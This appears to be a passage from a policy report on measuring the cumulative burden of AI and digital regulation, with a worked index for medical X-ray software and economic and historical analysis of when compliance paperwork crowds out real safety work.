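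To test the method, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but it was as low as 0.43 for individual codes. That is good enough for finding laws on a topic, but anyone building an index on a particular code would need to check that code's reliability.

AGORA's codes are less suited to measuring burden, because at the 2024 launch they applied to whole documents. The evaluation code, for instance, covers any text that requires or encourages systematic testing of AI systems. The codebook's example is an instruction to the US Secretary of Defense to set performance metrics, which places no duty on a company. AGORA also generally omits laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. It would include a guideline applying the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to discriminatory AI, but it leaves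 out the Act itself. This keeps the archive manageable, but an index based on it would miss most of the X-ray company's burden, because device law and injury law apply to AI without being written specifically about it.

For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) coded individual provisions from 101 instruments. The instruments come from places that regulate general-purpose AI but have no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. For each provision, they recorded details such as who has the duty, when it applies and whether it is legally binding. They looked at provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing and verification, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in one of these four areas, they recorded a "confirmed absence". Without that record,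 a zero in an index could mean either that no duty exists or that nobody looked.

Their results show why a count of provisions would be misleading. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas without any binding law. Of the provisions on risk assessment, 46% place the duty on a public authority rather than on those it regulates. Short's objection that many counted requirements bind only the government is therefore much more serious here than for the Canadian count.

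Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that a high count reflects dense text rather than strong duties, because they generally made one record per section of a document. Their categories also draw partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete. An index of burden would have a similar bias if its designers used one region's law as the template and looked for the same duties elsewhere.

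They also tested whether their findings depended on a debatable choice. They had included 12 instruments, containing 12% of the provisions, only because those instruments define generative AI. The main pattern held when they removed them. Index designers could likewise test whether their results depend on the weights they chose.

This dataset doesn't cover the X-ray company either, because its software isn't general-purpose AI. It also excludes the United States and court interpretations, which a liability estimate would need. For now, a researcher would have to code the company's duties by hand.

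### A worked index for the X-ray software

Each entry in such an index records who must do what, and under which law. The table below lists 16 duties that the X-ray company has as the developer, grouped into seven pieces of work. The hours are invented yearly averages, with set-up work spread over the product's life, for a case where all three laws apply in full. The shared hours are work that the company needs to do only once, minus the time it spends reconciling the laws.

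| Work | Data law | Device law | AI law | Shared hours | Hours after merging | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a legal ground for using scans | 60 | – | – | 0 | 60 | 3 |
| Assess and manage risks | 100 | 250 | 150 | −130 | 370 | 2 |
| Secure the data and software | 120 | 80 | 60 | −90 | 170 | 2 |
| Test performance and check for bias | – | 900 | 300 | −150 | 1,050 | 3 |
| Run a quality system | – | 600 | 300 | −180 | 720 | 3 |
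| Keep records, technical files and logs | 40 | 300 | 200 | −210 | 330 | 1 |
| Monitor the product after sale | – | 250 | 100 | −50 | 300 | 2 |
| **Total** | **320** | **2,380** | **1,110** | **−810** | **3,000** | **2.5 on average** |

Adding the three laws separately gives 3,810 hours. Removing the duplicates brings this down to 3,000, about a fifth less.

The penalty weight reflects what would probably happen if the company neglected the work. A 1 means that an authority would ask for a correction, a 2 that it would impose a fine, and a 3 that the company could lose the right to use its data or sell its product. If h is the hours and w the weight for each piece of work, the average is

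Σ wh / Σ h = 7,500 / 3,000 = 2.5.

The weights are judgments, but weighting by maximum fine would be worse. For a company with €10 million in turnover, the highest possible GDPR fine is €20 million. The AI Act's maximum for neglecting a provider's duties is only €300,000, because the Act caps fines for small companies at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. The MDR leaves fines to the member states. A ranking by maximum fine would put data law far above device law, even though the company could go out of business if it lost its device certificate.

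The last part of the profile is the expected liability, which is €100,000 a year assuming the company complies with the other laws. The three scores are then 3,000 hours, an average penalty weight of 2.5 and €100,000.

Combining these three scores into a single number requires weighting them. Suppose the same software is sold in two countries. Country A has the profile above, while Country B has fewer rules but makes it easier for patients to sue. For each score in the next table, the country with the higher figure gets 100 and the other gets a proportional score.

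| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours after merging | 3,000 (score 100) | 1,200 (score 40) |
| Average penalty weight | 2.5 (score 100) | 1.25 (score 50) |
| Expected liability per year | €100,000 (score 50) | €200,000 (score 100) |
| **Index with equal weights** | **83** | **63** |
| **Index with 60% on liability and 20% on each of the others** | **70** | **78** |

Country A has the heavier burden with equal weights, but Country B does if liability counts for 60%. The ranking changes when liability's weight passes about 52%, assuming the other two share the rest equally. The laws and the software are the same in the last two rows.

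Converting everything into euros still requires a choice of weights, because the price put on an hour of work determines how much hours count relative to other costs. At €32 an hour, and leaving out penalties, the yearly burden is €196,000 in Country A and €238,400 in Country B. At €100 an hour, which might be the rate for an outside consultant, it is €400,000 in A and €320,000 in B. The two countries are equal at about €56 an hour. Country A may therefore be the more heavily regulated for a start-up that has to hire consultants, and Country B for a large company with its own compliance staff.

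The liability score is also much less certain than the hours. Country A's expected liability falls to €40,000 if only 2% of injured patients win compensation, and rises to €200,000, the same as Country B's, if 10% do. An index like this should give a range for liability and show the profile beside the total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Selling in both countries would cost less than the two burdens added together. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that an AI company can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only its accompanying documents. If that is right, most of the extra cost of entering Country B would come from documentation and liability, because the company has already done the testing. The argument is weaker where a country requires changes to the model itself.

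### The EU's Digital Fitness Check

The closest official attempt at a cumulative assessment is the European Commission's Digital Fitness Check, which covers EU digital rules. According to CEPS's *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world*, the number of EU laws related to digitalisation rose from roughly 20 to 88 in a dozen years, and their average length doubled in two decades.

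The Commission opened a call for evidence on 19 November 2025, the day it proposed the amendments that later postponed parts of the AI Act. The call closed on 11 March 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation in inquiry on Digital Fitness Check*, it asked about the cumulative impact of digital rules on people, businesses and authorities. The Commission then planned to study how the laws interact, whether their concepts and scope are consistent, and how their enforcement systems work together. It intended to focus on simplification, especially for small and medium-sized companies.

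This scope is wider than that of a cost estimate because it includes effects on people. It could also cover the time companies lose reconciling different authorities' demands. In its plan, the Commission promises to examine how authorities cooperate and consult each other, according to a passage quoted in *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) by the Brussels think tank CERRE. CERRE also examines the causes of inconsistencies, including political incentives that discourage lawmakers from admitting that their priorities compete.

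*Notes from the IAPP Europe* (Pliauškaitė, 2026) reports that the call drew just under 200 submissions, over 60% from industry. Companies complained of more than 100 laws and over 270 regulators. They asked for common definitions, clear rules on which law takes precedence, and reusable impact assessments. Some wanted a moratorium on new digital laws. Smaller companies said they bear a disproportionate share of the burden and get too little guidance.

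The submissions help identify where rules may be duplicated, but they can't show how much duplication there is, because companies with complaints are more likely to write in than companies that have adapted to the rules. A separate consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, received over 4,000 submissions, so the small number here doesn't mean that people care little about digital rules.

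CCIA Europe wants EU lawmakers to assess the impact of major changes they make late in negotiations, which would make the burden easier to measure. At present, a duty can enter a law after the Commission has finished its cost estimate. For example, the AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so the study behind the 17% figure did not include its cost.

The deeper disagreement is about what to count. ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics think tank, wants the Commission to evaluate effects on innovation, competition and growth, and the EU to be ready to revise or repeal measures whose effects are negative or whose claimed benefits "remain uncertain". EDRi's *The digital rulebook is fit for purpose* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, argues that protections for people and society bring large benefits that are harder to quantify than businesses'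 short-term savings. It warns against "narrow metrics" and calls for stronger enforcement and, where there are gaps, new rules such as a ban on spyware.

EDRi has a point about measurement. If an hour of compliance work is easy to price and a prevented injury is not, a test that repeals rules with uncertain benefits will remove some good rules because nobody could measure their benefits. But difficulty measuring a rule's benefits isn't evidence that it has any. For some rules, the Commission could collect better evidence, for example by asking device makers how many faults their AI risk assessments found that their ordinary device checks had missed.

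The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) estimates that its 12 simplification packages and other measures could save companies and others €22.3 billion a year in recurring administrative costs. The estimate assumes that lawmakers adopt and fully carry out the proposals. It covers all areas of EU policy, not just digital law, and doesn't subtract the value of any protection that people might lose.

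Pliauškaitė expected the Commission to publish the results of the fitness check in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, simplification has continued. The work programme, published on 4 November 2026, includes further simplification of digital rules and a "broader digital transformation package". On the same day, the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* announced the yearly progress report of Henna Virkkunen, the digital policy commissioner. She intends to continue the "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. The announcement lists proposals, help desks and enforcement actions, but no measure of the combined burden. The Commission is changing the rules while it is still assessing them, which will make it harder to establish a baseline.

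### What an index can and cannot support

An index is most useful for following one product over time. A researcher could keep the X-ray software and the weights fixed while the laws change, just as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. In the worked example, the AI column should be empty until August 2028. Data and device law alone take at most 2,700 hours, so the total would rise by at least 300 hours when the AI Act's duties apply. This increase is more informative than the 1,110 hours the AI Act would take alone. The comparison becomes less reliable as years pass, because the software will change and AI tools may do some of the compliance work.

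Officials can also use the table to look for duplicates. Technical files and records have the most shared work, at 210 hours, followed by quality systems, at 180. Authorities that want to reduce the burden could start by accepting the same technical file. But some shared work may support a useful second check, so a high number of shared hours is only a reason to examine two duties together.

An index of this kind can't be used to judge safety, even though expected liability partly measures harm. In Country A, the software harms ten patients a year. If €200,000 is a fair value for each injury, the total harm is €2 million. The company expects to pay only €100,000 because 95% of the patients never win compensation, so the index includes only a twentieth of the harm.

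Suppose a new testing rule halves the number of injuries, making patients €1 million a year better off and reducing the company's expected liability by €50,000. The testing takes 2,000 hours at €32 an hour, which costs the company €64,000, so the index in euros rises by €14,000. A rule that required 2,000 hours of useless paperwork would raise it by €64,000. The index would show both rules as added burdens, and the €50,000 difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in the liability estimate, which depends on how many patients win their claims.

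## In theory, when does paperwork displace real safety work?

Economic theory can identify when paperwork displaces safety work, but it can't show whether a particular rule made a company's product safer or only added paperwork.

### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. One of its examples was the American dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and written expression. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

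Suppose a worker spends t₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one that the employer can't, and finds both equally tiring. If α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for another hour on each task, the worker does both only if

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂),

where C′ is what one more hour of work costs the worker in effort. The employer can't reward what nobody can measure, so α₂ is zero. Any reward for the first task then draws all the worker's time to it, and an employer who needs both tasks done does better to pay a fixed wage. This works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work without any extra reward.

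A regulator is in a similar position with an AI developer. Officials can check documents, and the penalty that the company avoids by writing them serves as the reward. They can't easily check how hard the engineers looked for faults. The developer does have some reason to look, since faults lead to lawsuits and lost customers. If it has a fixed number of specialist hours H, with d hours for documents and s hours for reducing risk, then

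d + s = H,

and the company does best to divide the hours so that the last one spent on documents saves it as much money as the last one spent on reducing risk. Heavier penalties for missing documents raise d, and every hour added to d comes out of s.

But the company counts only its own losses. In the worked index, the X-ray company expected to pay for a twentieth of the harm its software caused. An hour of testing that spares patients €1,000 of harm therefore saves the company about €50, leaving aside its reputation. An hour of form-filling that avoids €60 in expected fines looks better to the company.

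Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable task. Without their adjustment for the worker's dislike of risk, and applied to a regulator, the formula is

α = D − kS.

D is the harm to other people that an extra hour of paperwork prevents, and S is the harm that an extra hour of risk reduction prevents. k is the hours of risk reduction the company gives up for each extra hour of paperwork. Suppose D is €50 and S is €80.

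| Effect of an extra hour of documents on risk reduction | k | Best reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Takes away a full hour | 1 | −€30 |
| Takes away half an hour | 0.5 | €10 |
| Takes away nothing | 0 | €50 |
| Adds 12 minutes, because the documents make testing easier | −0.2 | €66 |

Because the figure is negative, the regulator should stop asking for the extra documents, even though they do some good. But when documents help the engineers, the regulator should reward the documents by more than they are worth on their own.

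The argument for weak incentives is less convincing for companies than for teachers. A teacher on a fixed wage will probably go on teaching creative thinking, but a developer that faces few penalties and few lawsuits might do little safety work of any kind. Paperwork can displace safety work only if the company would otherwise do some.

### A team of ten

Suppose a developer has ten safety specialists. Two write the documents that regulators require. The other eight test the product and fix about five serious faults each per year, or 40 in total. Then the required documents grow until writing them takes four people, and later six. The table gives the number of faults the team fixes in a year.

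| | Documents need 2 people | 4 people | 6 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can't hire, and the extra documents reveal nothing | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| The company hires enough people to cover the extra work | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| It can't hire, but each extra person on documents finds and fixes 3 faults | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| It can't hire, but each extra person on documents finds and fixes 6 faults | 40 | 42 | 44 |
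| It hires, and each extra person on documents finds and fixes 3 faults | 40 | 46 | 52 |

If E is the number of extra people on documents, v the number of faults each of them finds and fixes, and h the number of new staff, then

faults fixed = 40 − (5 − v)E + 5h.

With fixed staff, the extra documents improve safety only if v is more than 5, meaning that a person writing them finds more faults than a person testing. This is possible, because an engineer who has to state how many of the training scans came from women will notice if there are hardly any, which no amount of testing on a similar set of scans would have shown. With enough new staff, documents that reveal any faults make the product safer, though the company has to pay for the extra staff.

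The hiring case is a little too optimistic because somebody has to explain the product to the new people. If each of four new employees takes up a fifth of a tester's time, the team loses four faults' worth of testing and fixes 36 instead of 40. Across the industry, if every developer recruits from the same small pool of specialists, a company that recovers by hiring leaves another short of staff, at least until more people train for the work.

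The fixed-staff case is probably too pessimistic, because the table shows all testers as equally productive. A sensible manager would drop the least useful tests first. If the eighth tester fixes only two faults a year, it is better to have that person write documents that reveal three. A small documentation duty may therefore do no damage, even if a large one does a lot.

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to someone else. For a developer, this would mean a separate compliance department, which would protect the testers' time. But its staff would be less likely than testers to notice a fault while writing the documents, or to know what to do about it. Separation therefore makes sense when writing a document reveals nothing, but is a mistake when it reveals a lot. Software that writes the documents has the same advantage and drawback.

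Regulators can also keep paperwork from distracting companies without finding a way to reward work they can't see. In the model, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the incentives for competing tasks. A regulator might weaken the incentives for paperwork by limiting the length of a technical file or by accepting one the company wrote for another authority.

### What liability adds

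Liability can reward safety work that no official ever sees, because it depends on the harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, compared it with regulation. A company spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Ideally it would minimise x + p(x)h. But victims sue only with probability q, and the company can't pay more than its assets y, so under liability alone it minimises

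x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

and usually spends too little. Regulation has a different weakness. Officials don't know how much harm each company could do, so they set one minimum for all. It is too strict for the less dangerous companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

When a company faces both a required minimum and liability, it spends the higher of the minimum and the amount that liability makes worthwhile. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company.

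| Companies' assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best minimum spending on care | Companies that spend more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation alone | – | $86.12 | None |
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

A company that could do $100,000 of harm should ideally spend about $92. It spends $86.12 under regulation alone, but about $89 when the $70 minimum is combined with strong liability. The lower minimum also saves the less dangerous companies money. If companies have assets of $60,000 and an even chance of being sued, liability is too weak to change what any of them do.

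In this model, a minimum never makes a company less careful, but it would if meeting the minimum protected the company from lawsuits. If spending $70 were a complete defence, the most dangerous company would stop there instead of spending $89, because spending more would not reduce its liability. The regulator would then have to raise the minimum back to $86.12. The damage would be worse if the minimum covered only documents, since the company could stop before doing any testing. Shavell notes that compliance generally gives no such immunity. The EU's Product Liability Directive takes the same approach with one narrow exception, but some American statutes come closer to providing a full defence.

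Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, looked at companies that don't know how much care a court will demand. They assumed a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if the court finds it took too little care. Extra care benefits such a company by making accidents less costly and a finding of negligence less likely.

Suppose that the company's expected harm is €400,000 and that a court has a 50% chance of finding it negligent. Another €10,000 of testing would reduce the expected harm by €10,000, so the company is already testing the ideal amount. Because it would pay for the harm only half the time, this reduction saves it €5,000. If courts are fairly predictable, the extra testing might also lower the chance of a negligence finding by two percentage points, which saves another €8,000. The total saving of about €13,000 is more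 than the testing costs, so the company tests more than it should. If courts are very unpredictable, the chance might fall by only half a point, which saves €2,000. The total saving is then about €7,000, and the company tests too little.

A minimum standard raises care because no court will accept less than the minimum. This helps when courts are unpredictable but makes things worse when companies are already too cautious. Kolstad and colleagues mention genetic engineering as a technology with great legal uncertainty and car accidents as a familiar risk with little. AI is probably closer to genetic engineering for now, which favours a minimum. They also found that, where liability applies, the minimum should normally be below the ideal level of care.

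The same arithmetic can explain defensive paperwork. A €10,000 file that prevents no harm, but lowers the chance of losing in court by three percentage points, saves this company €12,000. Liability rewards real safety work only as far as courts can tell it from a good file. But courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check everyone (Shavell, 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). A court can therefore go through one company's emails and test results in far more detail than an inspector could.

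### Objections to combining the two

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that Shavell's result depends on courts persistently awarding too little. If only one victim in 20 wins compensation, courts could multiply the award by 20. If all companies had the same assets, combining regulation and liability would then do no better than using whichever works best alone. For the X-ray software, this would mean awarding €4 million for a €200,000 injury, but European courts generally award only compensation. Schmitz also showed that the combination can still do better when companies' assets differ, because the regulatory minimum restrains the poor ones while liability motivates the rich ones. This applies to AI, where a ten-person start-up may compete with a company worth billions.

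The regulatory minimum may not have to be precise. DeGeest and Dari-Mattiacci (2005), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, found that a company facing imperfect liability may be tempted to fall far short of the ideal level of care, but not slightly short of it. A fairly low minimum rules out falling far short, and liability then gives the company reason to take the ideal level of care. This supports having regulators enforce a few basic duties and leaving anything beyond them to the courts.

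Unlike Shavell or Kolstad and colleagues, Bhole and Wagner (2008) separate the work that regulators can see from the work they can't. In *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, they find that combining regulation with strict liability can be worthwhile even when companies can afford to pay for all the harm they do.

*Standards and Incentives in Safety Regulation* (Reinshagen, 2010) models a government that licenses a hazardous plant. Officials can check the construction and the staff's qualifications, but not whether managers press people to bend the rules. If the company couldn't pay for a disaster, the government demands more of the measures it can check than is efficient and gets too little of the other safety work. The imbalance grows as the company's ability to pay shrinks. The excess arises because the government gives no weight to the company's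 profits. The two kinds of work don't compete for time in this model.

In a second model by Reinshagen, which does count the company's costs, the excess disappears if the two kinds of work don't affect each other. If visible measures can partly replace hidden work and liability is weak enough, the best standard for visible measures is above the level that would be ideal if the company did everything it should. This is a problem for critics of documentation rules, because paperwork can displace little hidden work at a company that would do little of it anyway.

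### Who decides what counts as compliance

In all these models, lawmakers and courts decide what counts as care, and companies respond. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies also shape the standard. American law banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up grievance procedures, evaluation systems and anti-harassment policies. Companies, and later courts, came to treat having these as compliance.

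Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere existence of such procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judges couldn't observe. A related analysis, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers did much better when judges relied on the procedures uncritically. The judges weren't necessarily wrong in each case, since some employers with good procedures probably do discriminate less.

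If Edelman is right, paperwork can crowd out more safety work even without any new rule. As courts come to accept certain files as evidence of care, an hour spent on those files saves the company more money and an hour of testing saves it less. The multitask model takes these rewards as given, so it can't explain why they would shift toward paperwork. Edelman's account also weakens the case for liability as a backstop, because the judges who are supposed to check whether the documents reflect real safety work end up trusting them.

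*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's work, lists three things that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. Much of AI law is ambiguous, most of its technical standards are missing, and law firms and consultants already sell interpretations of it. Outcomes are easier to measure for some AI products than for others. A later scan may reveal a collapsed lung that the software missed, but a rejected job applicant rarely finds out whether the software was biased. Symbolic compliance therefore seems more likely for hiring tools than for medical devices.

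Symbolic procedures may still do some good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of legal compliance are not always harmful, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions such structures might work. For example, a company might set up a fault-reporting channel just to satisfy an inspector, but its engineers might then use it.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described auditing as a "ritual of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking its own work rather than the work itself, because that is all they have time for. An auditor of the X-ray company might confirm that it has a procedure for bias tests and that a manager signed the latest one, without running any scans through the software.

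Power expected organisations to respond to audits in one of two ways. Some keep the audit separate from their real work, which takes up a few people's time. Others let it change the work. For example, engineers might prefer standard tests that leave a tidy record to open-ended attempts to make the system fail. They would then find fewer faults in the same number of testing hours. The team-of-ten calculation leaves this out because it assumes that a tester always fixes five faults.

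Power also observed that audit failures tend to lead to more auditing. In an economic model, a regulator who learns that an audit missed a serious fault should trust such audits less. But more auditing can be a sensible response if the earlier audits were too rare or too shallow, so an increase in auditing alone doesn't prove Power right. New audits that again examined records rather than the product would be better evidence.

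### When to expect crowding out

Paperwork is most likely to displace safety work when four conditions hold at once. Researchers can test how much each condition matters by comparing companies or products that differ in that condition but are otherwise similar.

1. *Expert labour is fixed.* The company can't find enough people who understand its product, so the testers write the documents. If companies that can hire easily cut their testing just as much after a new rule, a shortage of experts is not the reason.
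2. *Regulators judge duties by documents.* A company that files a good report passes, whatever its engineers did. It would count against this condition if inspectors began testing products themselves and companies still did no more risk reduction than before. Records showing that engineers find as many faults per hour while writing as they do while testing would mean that the documents are not displacing anything, and are not what safety researchers call "clutter".
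3. *Nobody is good at detecting the real risk.* Companies should then neglect faults that stay hidden for years more than faults that customers notice within weeks. If a new documentation duty reduces the search for both kinds equally, detection matters less than the theory implies.
4. *The company pays little for the harm that remains.* Cuts in testing should be largest where companies have few assets or a legal defence. American device law offers a possible comparison, since full premarket approval shields makers from lawsuits much more than clearance does. If makers of approved devices kept up their testing after sale as well as makers of cleared devices did, this would count against the condition, though only weakly, because approved devices also face stricter federal review.

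## What happened where safety rules piled up in other industries?

Safety rules have accumulated for decades in nuclear power, construction and health care, and people in all three have complained that paperwork takes time away from safety. Most of the evidence for this comes from workers and managers describing their own jobs. A few researchers have counted injuries, medical errors or pollution instead, and their results are more favourable to regulation.

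### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Until then, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, had concentrated on approving new ones. After the accident, it tightened its rules on training and emergencies, stationed inspectors permanently at every plant, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

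*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) cites a 1981 survey in which nuclear plant operators claimed that constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1994, several utilities hired the consulting firm Towers Perrin to assess the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The consultants concluded that the official rules kept plants safe, but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, which diverted resources from safety. In their survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution from the NRC for refusing its requests.

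The utilities paid for that study, but the NRC's own inspector general found part of the same problem in 1995. Inspectors were supposed to concentrate on the issues that mattered most for safety but had no clear idea how to do so. In 1997 the inspector general also criticised the agency for enforcing minor rules too strictly, while Congress's auditors complained that it let some plants leave safety deficiencies uncorrected. Both criticisms can be right, because inspectors who focus on minor breaches have less time for serious ones.

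In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process after trying it at eight reactors. Inspectors now grade each problem by its importance for safety, from green through white and yellow to red, and the agency's response depends on the grade. The industry praised the change, as did a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC.

It is much harder to say whether the plants became safer. No commercial reactor in the United States has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is only weak evidence that the new system reduced the risk. Suppose that 100 reactors each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown every year. The chance of getting through 25 years without one is about 78%. If the new system had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 61%.

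Electricity output is easier to measure. According to Longstreth and colleagues, American nuclear plants operated just over 60% of the time in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90% by 2000. Most of this improvement came before the new system, so the system can't have caused it. A plant that runs without interruption also isn't necessarily safe. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had good grades under the new system at the time. Investigators blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety, among other failures, so pressure to produce can displace safety work just as paperwork can.

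### The "cumulative effects of regulation" programme

The new system didn't end the complaints. In 2011 NRC staff proposed that the agency consider the "cumulative effects of regulation" whenever it wrote a rule. Under their 2012 definition, quoted in the *Industry Paper on the Commission's Proposed Initiative for Improving Nuclear Safety* (2013), these effects occur when a plant has to carry out several complex requirements in a short time with limited staff, which can "potentially distract" people from other duties that ensure safety. The NRC thus accepted in principle that its rules could crowd out safety work. But the definition mainly covers new requirements that arrive together, not the burden of all the rules in force.

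The programme mostly changed how the NRC wrote rules. The agency promised to talk to companies earlier, publish draft guidance alongside each draft rule, and ask explicitly about cumulative effects. It didn't always get answers. Minutes of an NRC advisory committee record a member asking about the lack of responses on two draft letters, one about spent-fuel pools and the other about natural hazards at fuel plants. Perhaps the letters added little burden, or companies were too busy to reply.

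The industry wanted to go further and let each plant rank its pending work by importance. The NRC had tried something similar at two Connecticut plants in the 1980s, partly because operators often argued that their own planned improvements mattered at least as much as the agency's requirements.

John Butler of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, made the same argument to the NRC in 2015. In his slides, *Cumulative Effects of Regulation and Risk Prioritization Initiative* (Butler, 2015), he argued that ranking would let plants make important improvements sooner, after "competing regulatory priorities" had delayed them. Such delays would be a direct case of crowding out, but Butler doesn't name any of the delayed improvements or say how long the delays lasted.

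In its 2013 paper, the industry also complained that its workload had grown "despite improvement in industry's compliance and safety record". If safety improved while the workload grew, the workload can't have done overwhelming damage to safety. It may still have slowed the improvement, but the industry did not estimate how much faster plants would have improved under a lighter load.

NRC staff (2015) took up part of the proposal. They recommended adding a risk-based ranking to existing procedures, exploring a panel of internal experts, and testing separate schedules for individual plants when new rules came in.

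### What three nuclear rules cost

The programme also led the Nuclear Energy Institute to compare what companies had spent on three rules with what the NRC had predicted. *Summary of September 19, 2013, Public Meeting on Cumulative Effects of Regulation* (Inverso, 2013) records a discussion of the early results. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reported the NRC's estimate for the security rule.

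| Rule | Who supplied data | Cost figures | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | 5 reactors | $10.5 million on average | An NRC official called the rule voluntary; the industry disagreed |
| Security | 12 sites | NRC estimate of $1.7 million per site at first, then about $600,000 a year | Sites carried out the rule in different ways |
| Worker fatigue | 7 reactors at 2 companies | $1–2 million per plant shutdown for required days off | This was only part of the additional cost |

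A representative of Entergy, which operates nuclear plants, said that actual costs differed from the estimates by "orders of magnitude". The NRC's estimates may well have been poor. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Regulatory Analysis Process* (2015) found that the office responsible for reactors had one experienced cost estimator and four vacancies, and that the agency's main guidance dated from 1997 and 2004. The auditors also looked at the industry's comparison, but they didn't recalculate any costs.

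The industry's cost figures are also hard to check because companies compiled them in different ways and kept the details confidential. An NRC official suspected that some of the costs attributed to fire protection came from other, mandatory requirements.

Even an accurate figure for the fire rule wouldn't show whether it crowded out other safety work, because the comparison covered only costs and not what the plants' engineers stopped doing. The Nuclear Energy Institute's representative attributed the $10.5 million to the large amount of documentation. The NRC official thought that about half had probably gone to contractors for probabilistic risk assessment, a method of estimating how likely various chains of failures are to cause an accident. That work produces a document, but a plant can use it to decide which cables or pumps to protect first.

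An earlier attempt to add up the burden had the same limitation. In 1981 the GAO, Congress's auditor, examined four electric utilities, which reported over $1.4 billion in past and expected spending to comply with rules from eight federal agencies and various states. A chapter heading in the report calls compliance costly but its adverse effects "minimal". The effects it discusses are on the reliability of the electricity supply and on customers' bills.

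### The reply from the Union of Concerned Scientists

In a letter to the NRC's commissioners, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) conceded the industry's main premise, that "misallocation of limited resources can undermine nuclear safety". But David Lochbaum, the nuclear engineer who wrote the letter, objected to the proposed remedy because a plant can rank its work sensibly only if it judges risks well, and he had evidence that plants underestimated risks.

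Lochbaum compared 11 pairs of risk estimates for safety violations that the NRC had graded yellow or red. Each pair gave the company's and the NRC's estimates of how much the violation had raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The NRC's estimate was higher every time. It was twice the company's for a violation at the Oconee plant in South Carolina and nearly 800 times the company's for one at Watts Bar in Tennessee. The median ratio was about 16.

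This sample exaggerates the disagreement. A violation gets a yellow or red grade only if the NRC considers it serious, so cases in which the NRC's estimate was lower than the plant's would rarely make the list. Still, a plant that used its own figures would treat a typical violation on the list as about a sixteenth as risky as the NRC did, and might do other work first.

Lochbaum also suspected that cost influenced which risks companies took seriously. The industry had opposed moving spent fuel out of crowded pools within about six years, arguing that workers would be exposed to more radiation. The owners of three closed plants then announced that they would move their fuel on roughly that schedule, which saved them money. NRC staff who watched trials of the ranking method shared some of his concern and warned that the method could lead to "continual deferral" of corrections.

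Lochbaum also complained that the NRC was too slow to resolve safety problems. In 2013, 95% of its pending licensing actions, such as amendments and exemptions, were no more than a year old, but a problem with the sumps that supply emergency cooling water had been open for more than 18 years. He accepted that safety problems are more complex than licensing, but saw no good reason for a delay that long. He also argued that settling old problems would free up staff at both the plants and the NRC.

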